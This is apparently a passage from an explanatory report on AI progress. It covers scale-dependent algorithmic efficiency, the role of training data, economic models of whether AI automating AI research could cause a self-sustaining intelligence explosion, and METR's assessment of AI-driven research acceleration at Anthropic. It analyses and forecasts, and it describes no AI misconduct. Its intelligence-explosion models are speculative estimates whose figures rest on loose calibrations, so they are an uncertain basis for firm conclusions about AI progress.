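The researchers later revised the two savings to 7.9 and 29, which lowers the exponent to 0.38 and the result at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to about 9,000.

Developers can increase the saving from 7.9 to 9,000 without inventing anything new, by training the same design with more compute. If they use four times as much compute each year, efficiency measured against the LSTM grows by a factor of 4<sup>0.38</sup>, or about 1.7, a year. If they stop increasing compute, the saving stays the same.

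Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two approaches perform about equally well around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but that the newer one reduces the compute needed almost tenfold at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

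The first version of the paper breaks down the total gain over the LSTM at that scale as follows.

| Change | Saving at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to the original Transformer | 846-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | almost 10-fold | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2-fold | Treated as constant |
| Four later refinements together | 1.33-fold | No |
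| Total | 21,400-fold | |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each word passes through only part of the network, which saves computation. The researchers took the twofold figure from other studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found larger savings, one of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. In each paper, the saving grew with compute. Their estimates differ widely, but if the saving does grow with compute, only the 1.33-fold gain in the table is independent of scale.

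### What the growth is measured against

When a saving depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models show no growth compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

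The exponential growth in efficiency measured against LSTMs comes entirely from growth in compute, so it would stop if companies stopped building larger data centres. A forecast of effective compute that extends this trend while holding compute constant would therefore be too high.

The idea of scale-dependence is better supported than the figures for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The largest experiments used around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Forethought puts today's largest runs at about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In the revised paper, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. When the researchers changed the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping performance at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

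The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Engineers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. Still, the Transformer's advantage grew within the measured range, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gained more from additional compute. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the measured progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

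### How much of the progress is data

The accounting so far leaves out most of the effect of better training data. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary web text. Training on mathematics exercises may do little to improve those predictions, even if it makes a model much better at mathematics.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which he says is far better despite having an almost identical design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code, while Qwen3's developers used large amounts of artificially generated material aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

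He admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. As a simple test, he suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute, to see which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

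These two gains also don't multiply. Their product is 44, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is close to the 14.7 you get by adding the two separate increases to the starting level (1 + 11 + 2.7). Patel and Han conclude that data and model improvements are mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That may be true of the scores, but the compute figures show a lot of overlap.

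The experiment strongly supports Millidge for small models. The largest runs today use about ten million times as much compute, and the balance could be different for them. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to be selective about its training text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Some model improvements help more as compute grows. Patel and Han think the main value of research on model design has been to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their small runs could hardly measure that benefit.

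Most of the text collections in the experiment also come from the same archive of the public web. Developers can select from it more carefully, but the gains will run out. Patel and Han did not test alternatives such as artificially generated text and material written by experts.

Expert material is expensive. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers. He thinks it plausible that spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year. Progress from this source does not require larger training runs, but it does require more spending each year, as in the example of the saver with the rising salary. Millidge came to expect slower progress towards human-level AI because developers needed so much expert work to teach their models each skill.

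### Where a 600-fold price cut came from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, tries to separate the sources of progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He reaches this estimate by allowing a factor of two to three for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another two for those they did not test.

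Byrnes puts better data in a separate category, along with methods that let models handle longer texts. He also separates out changes that he thinks can't be properly described in terms of efficiency, such as reasoning and tool use.

His remaining category is engineering work that gets more out of particular chips. It can bring large savings when the first version of a program is poor, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity. A commenter on his post collected figures for the share of their chips' theoretical speed that developers achieved in large training runs. The share was 30% for one system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers have been working hard to keep this share from falling as they connect more chips.

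Counting such work as algorithmic progress can inflate estimates of effective compute. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of chip capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but its researchers get no more from each chip than before. If it also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects this explains part of a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year.

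Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold.

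Only the hardware figure rests on an independent estimate, and Byrnes chose the others to show that his account could fit the total. Removing the hardware gain from the total still leaves a fall in cost of about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Removing the engineering gain as well leaves 1.7-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57. Both comparisons involve small models, so neither includes the extra savings from training the same design at a larger scale.

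Several commenters thought Byrnes's estimates were too low. One listed more than a dozen recent techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that the commenter credited with doubling efficiency. A co-author of the paper replied that these techniques came after the period they studied, which ended in 2023. Another commenter objected to leaving reasoning out of the efficiency figures, since a small model that can reason may match a much larger one that cannot. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how quickly the compute needed to train useful capabilities is falling. For the same reason, the pre-training figures cannot settle how fast efficiency is growing now.

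### If compute stopped growing

The table lists estimates of what drives efficiency and what would happen to each driver if training runs stayed at their current size. The rows use different measures, so they can't be multiplied to get a total.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | With compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs with existing methods | about 1.7-fold against LSTMs, if compute quadruples | Stops immediately |
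| Changes to model design that work at any scale | 1.1-fold from Gundlach and colleagues' figures, up to 1.3-fold by Byrnes's estimate | Continues |
| Better data | 1.5-fold in small models | Continues while developers can find or buy better data |
| Post-training | No reliable rate; reasoning gave roughly 10-fold once | Probably continues in part |

For pre-training, Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year is the best available, because they compared old and new methods at the same level of compute. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every 18 months, compared with under eight months at the usual estimate of threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, Patel and Han's growth rate is about two fifths of the usual one.

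Forethought got a somewhat higher share using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. But almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. Progress at a fixed scale was much slower after that, so the 13-month doubling time is a poor guide to progress in an ordinary year.

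Post-training could make the surviving share larger. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, and Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from rewards. If so, reasoning required larger models to work, but developers who already have such models could keep improving them without more compute.

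Researchers could also discover a new method that pays off at today's scale. A method as important as the Transformer would bring its full compute saving at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as soon as developers adopted it. Forethought argues that larger runs make such methods easier to notice, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method becomes too large to miss. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would therefore lose one way of finding these methods, though there may still be undiscovered ones that work at the current scale.

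If spending on compute grew only as fast as the economy, the earlier estimate was that the time horizon would double every 7 to 18 months or so. These figures can narrow that range. Efficiency would grow 1.57-fold a year and compute 1.34-fold, so effective compute would grow about 2.1-fold, compared with 13.5-fold if compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency triples. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to a little over a year. It could be longer if researchers found fewer improvements with less compute for experiments, and shorter if post-training kept producing gains as large as those from reasoning.

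## When AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

The forecasts of slower growth assumed that people would keep doing most of the research. If AI systems did more of it, progress could keep its pace or speed up even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

Economists usually study this possibility with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Each year, researchers produce improvements in proportion to *L*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>, where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown has the same form, with compute for experiments in place of labour. In both models, a positive *β* means that improvements get harder to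 find.

The exponent 1 − *β* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. With outside inputs fixed, it determines whether doubling times get longer or shorter. After efficiency doubles, the next doubling requires an improvement twice as large. If the elasticity is *ε*, the flow has also grown by a factor of 2<sup>*ε*</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1−*ε*</sup> times as long. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

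| Elasticity | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Some researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which capability reaches infinity on a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally.

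Ord points out that the model leaves out the time a company needs to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Improvements therefore feed back in steps. If the elasticity is 1.5 and each step takes six months, efficiency has grown only 17-fold after 42 months, by which time the model without steps has already reached infinity. After five years, efficiency has grown about 410-fold, compared with 32-fold if it had doubled every year. Growth is still faster than exponential, but efficiency never reaches infinity unless the length of the steps shrinks towards zero. Burtsev's model has a similar limit. If each development cycle takes six months and doubles the effect of an improvement, more research spending cannot make that effect double faster than every six months.

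### Steady growth can hide falling returns

Suppose that *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, so the elasticity is 0.5 and growth would keep slowing with a fixed research staff. If the staff doubles every year, efficiency can double every year too. Each year, the larger staff multiplies the flow of improvements by 1.41 and the better algorithms multiply it by another 1.41, which together double it. A chart of efficiency would show a perfect exponential. If hiring then stopped, the next doubling would take about 14 months, the one after that 20 and the third 29.

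Cunningham and colleagues take their evidence of falling returns in traditional industries from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has taken ever more labour and capital to sustain, according to Ord, though it looks like a technology improving itself at a constant rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the elasticity below 1 when they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

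*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, describes research by Fort and coauthors, who find that firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. They also find that something affecting all firms equally has slowed their growth. If so, slow economic growth is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But forecasting AI progress requires a narrower figure, how much a given amount of research improves algorithmic efficiency, and a firm's growth is a poor guide to that.

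### Adding AI to the research staff

When AI systems help with research, efficiency affects the flow of improvements by a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more effort produces more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along this route and add the product to the elasticity in the Jones model. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

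*s* + *p* × *q* × *c* > 1.

Here *s* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the flow of improvements, and *p* is the effect of research effort on that flow. The effect of AI capability on research effort is *q*, and the effect of efficiency on capability is *c*. All four are elasticities. Subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s* gives a product of three terms:

[*p*/(1 − *s*)] × *q* × *c* > 1.

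The division is valid if *s* is below 1, meaning research would not accelerate without AI's help. In the Jones model, *p* is *λ* and 1 − *s* is *β*, so the first term is *λ*/*β*, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 1%, its algorithms eventually become *λ*/*β* percent more efficient than they would otherwise have been.

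The product, which we can call the strength of the loop, determines the effect of that extra 1% of research effort. The extra effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which adds more research effort. If this adds more than 1%, the additions grow with each round. If it adds only 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, and the effect dies out after roughly doubling the original gain. AI can therefore speed up research considerably without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

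The loop could also pass the threshold while people still did part of the research. In this model, machines that could design better machines would not lead to an intelligence explosion if improvements got harder to find faster than AI researchers got better. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

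### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues then assign values to the three terms. They cannot observe *λ* and *β* separately, but when efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research, *λ*/*β*, is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

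They use the ECI for *c*. Across models, the score is roughly 6.5 points higher when training compute is about 2.7 times greater, or about 15 points higher when it is ten times greater. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute would.

The remaining term is *q*, the extra research effort from one more point on the index. With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, the product of the three terms exceeds 1 if *q* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

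No study measures *q* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from reported uplift. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not convincingly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that uplift evenly over the 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point.

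The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching that threshold would have required an almost twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

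### What happens when the inputs change

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The loop sustains its acceleration if its strength is above 1.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year, not threefold | 0.23 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Uplift is 1.4-fold | 0.14 |
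| Fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research | 0.19 |
| The latest point adds twice the average | 1.13 |

Growth in research effort is the least problematic input in the historical data. Each year, staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the supply of chips grew 3.3-fold. If salaries make up about a third of research spending, as one estimate of training costs suggests, total effort grew 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. It is therefore reasonable to assume threefold growth up to 2025. That may be too low for 2026, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than efficiency, the return to research is below 1.

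The growth rate of efficiency matters more. If efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 37% for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, far more than the estimated 9%. If it grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess, 7% would be enough, and the estimate already exceeds that.

The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which gives a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. If a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, effective compute has been growing about 8.6-fold a year. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, training compute would have shrunk. If training compute grew 4.5-fold, efficiency grew only about 1.9-fold, which would lower the strength of the loop to about 0.33. This check depends on the 6.5-point slope and the estimates of training compute, both of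 which are based largely on models from before 2025.

The scale of the index doesn't affect the result, because if Epoch AI made each point twice as large, *c* would halve and *q* would double. But improvements that depend on the scale of training would make the 6.5 figure too high for a loop that runs on fixed compute. With compute fixed, researchers might look for methods that suit smaller training runs. They have had little reason to do so while compute was growing quickly, so past data may understate what they could find.

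The fourfold uplift figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive, since research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort in the model's sense, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies total effort by 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6, which is less than 3% per point.

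Averaging over 16 points introduces an error in the opposite direction. The first few points after February 2025 may have added very little, and the latest ones much more. If the contribution per point rose steadily from zero, the latest point would add about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. The average could therefore stay below the threshold for some time after the loop had become strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think *q* has probably been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

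### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2 in the terms used here. The figure from Cunningham and colleagues would have to rise only 1.8-fold.

Plausible corrections to the uplift figure would account for most of that gap. Applying the fourfold uplift to a third of research gives a strength of 0.19, and a 1.4-fold uplift gives 0.14. Cunningham and colleagues use a generous survey answer in their calibration to show that the loop falls short even then, so their figure is better read as an upper estimate of the average effect than as a best guess.

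Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *q* without surveys, using the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. Older studies imply that one more point on the ECI is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, *q* is that percentage multiplied by the share spent on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows that share. If it were a tenth, *q* would be 1.5% to 3%, and the strength of the loop would again be 0.1 to 0.2. For *q* to reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI.

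Naam's estimate therefore plausibly describes the loop up to mid-2026. Since then, METR's November assessment has attributed most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI. But critics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, attribute it to faster growth in compute spending.

Naam also expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because research has diminishing returns. The estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak today isn't enough to establish this prediction, because it doesn't measure how fast the loop is getting stronger. At OpenAI, the use of AI for research coding multiplied within months. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

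### When each step costs more

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argued that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their case that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

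Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each step would take more research effort than the last. If the index gains about the same number of points each year while research effort triples, a point takes about three times as much effort as it did a year earlier, yet the return to research can still be 1. The rising effort per point is good evidence that *s* is below 1, so research would not accelerate without AI's help. But it doesn't show whether AI will supply enough extra effort to make up for the falling returns.

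Garicano and Imas look mainly at how hard improvements are to find, while Naam compares the strength of the whole feedback loop with the threshold for sustaining acceleration. If AI continues to contribute little to research, both analyses lead to the same forecast. If its contribution grows quickly, falling returns slow the acceleration but may not prevent it.

The condition also doesn't account for whether companies would be willing to pay rising costs. Even if progress could speed up with fixed inputs, companies would still have to pay for those inputs. If the next improvement costs three times as much and brings in no more revenue, a company may decide not to pursue it.

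### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

A company that suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers would not also have a thousand times as many chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In the table below, research effort combines labour and experimental compute with equal weight, and compute stays fixed. In the middle column, effort is the square root of (labour × compute), so more labour can raise effort without limit. In the right-hand column, effort is 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute), which makes it hard to substitute one input for the other.

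| Research labour | Research effort if labour can partly replace experiments | Research effort if it mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.998 |

In the right-hand column, an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort. *q* falls towards zero as labour grows, so the loop weakens and any acceleration stops until the company gets more compute.

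Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to reality by looking at how much companies shift their spending towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper when wages or the price of compute change. The size of that shift shows how well the inputs replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether researchers need larger experiments as training runs get larger. If they can test most ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips allows many more experiments than if each test has to be nearly as large as the final run.

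AI companies could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option, which Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped very little but doubling both helped a lot, the model in the right-hand column would be the better one.

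The quality of AI researchers may matter as well as their number. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, concludes that a world with GPT-3 and any number of people still would not produce unlimited algorithmic progress. According to the same discussion, the Jones model is very simple and could be wrong in either direction, because it may leave out both bottlenecks and ways around them.

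One experiment suggests that adding more of the same AI labour brings rapidly diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of people. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one well-studied task, and a better model might achieve much larger gains. The result is still evidence against forecasts that simply multiply the number of AI researchers.

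These limits are strictest when compute is fixed, but companies have been adding chips, and AI researchers could make each additional chip more valuable. Compute would then determine how fast progress accelerates, but would not necessarily prevent acceleration.

### Accelerations that run out

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. AI systems will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts.

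Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further improvements to the same process can save at most another 0.5 units, so progress stalls until AI also learns to improve the other. Some gains also have a limit, such as those from using more of a chip's capacity.

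AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results quickly and with little computing power. They can easily measure whether a change makes a trained model run faster, but they may have to train several large models to judge a new model design. An early acceleration could therefore come mainly from engineering work whose gains are limited, while the harder search for new designs continues at about the same pace.

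Burtsev's model gives a similar result. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. When the ratio is above 1, improvements amplify themselves from one generation of AI to the next. In one version of the model, the rate at which research gets harder is inversely proportional to the distance left to a limit on capability. If the feedback stays constant and the ratio starts at 2.5, the ratio falls to 1 and self-amplification ends when AI has covered 60% of the distance. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away and start another period of amplification.

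The acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at other work, because the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across most economically useful abilities. The acceleration might still spread, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make systems learn from much less data.

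### The case for a strong loop

The calibration describes AI systems that assist researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as AI takes over research tasks. Ord explains the simplest case, in which an AI system can do research as well as a person. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of that system.

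Research labour *L* is then proportional to compute multiplied by *A*. Substituting this into the Jones model makes the flow of improvements proportional to *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>. With compute fixed, the elasticity exceeds 1 if the return to research, *λ*/*β*, is above 1. The effect of AI capability on research effort, which was the weakest part of the calibration, no longer matters because better efficiency directly adds researchers.

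In the calibration, the return to research was exactly 1. At that value, fully automated research would be on the boundary between steady exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration. Today, the feedback from AI progress to AI research is much too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. This difference explains much of the disagreement between people who look at how much AI speeds up research now and people who look at full automation.

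The case weakens if experiments are a bottleneck. The return of 1 comes from years in which companies increased both labour and compute. If AI adds only labour, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, the loop is about a third as strong. But this version counts only the number of AI researchers, and Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent.

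In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider whether AI could also strengthen the loop by speeding up the training of its successor, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. They do not expect such gains to continue indefinitely. As Ord notes, training time would eventually reach a minimum, but a period of very fast growth could come first.

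The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith, argues that AI's contribution to research could rise suddenly. AI systems went from poor to excellent at mathematics within a few years because they could check their answers and practise thousands of times, and Patel thinks AI research is similar enough for the same to happen there. The comparison is more convincing for tasks such as speeding up code than for choosing which experiments to run, where each answer may take weeks and a large amount of compute.

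*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats these two effects separately. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, while more efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration with fixed compute and human labour requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is close to the minimum rate needed. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, and the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all other inputs combined. The 49% depends on his model and the ranges he chose for its inputs, so it is not a measured probability, but it is consistent with a return to research close to 1.

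Other loops could help if the software loop is too weak alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that improvements in one field can speed up research in another. Suppose that 1% better software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.7% and the flow of chip improvements by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips raise the flow of chip improvements by 0.7% and the flow of software improvements by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, but when both get 1% better, each flow rises by about 1.1%, which is enough to sustain one. Burtsev finds that when companies learn from each other, the industry as a whole can similarly amplify its progress even if each company's own loop is too weak.

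The loop through revenue and chips could also help sustain the acceleration. When Cunningham and colleagues include it in their condition, they add the strengths of the separate loops. If the software loop had a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would need to contribute at least 0.44 for the total to reach 1. There is too little data to tell whether they do.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that even if software progress levelled off, acceleration could continue through better chip technology and then through the automated production of more chips. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. This acceleration would start more gradually than one driven by software alone, because companies would have to build factories as well as write code. Designing chips or building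 factories would lengthen each round of the cycle that Ord describes, and the early rounds could take years.

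## What AI companies' records show about faster AI research

Cunningham and colleagues were least certain about how much AI adds to research, which people outside the AI companies can hardly observe. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

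### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute Anthropic used for different kinds of training, and measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic shared more than the two had first agreed. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up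 the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore had to take much of its data from the company it was assessing.

### How METR measured the pace

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, which is the ratio mentioned earlier. At the new rate, models make about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as they made in two at the old rate. If the index and the time horizon track the same ability, the horizon's doubling time would be roughly half what it was.

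The result depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
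| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure in the system card, a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, was lower because it left out the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of the report. METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

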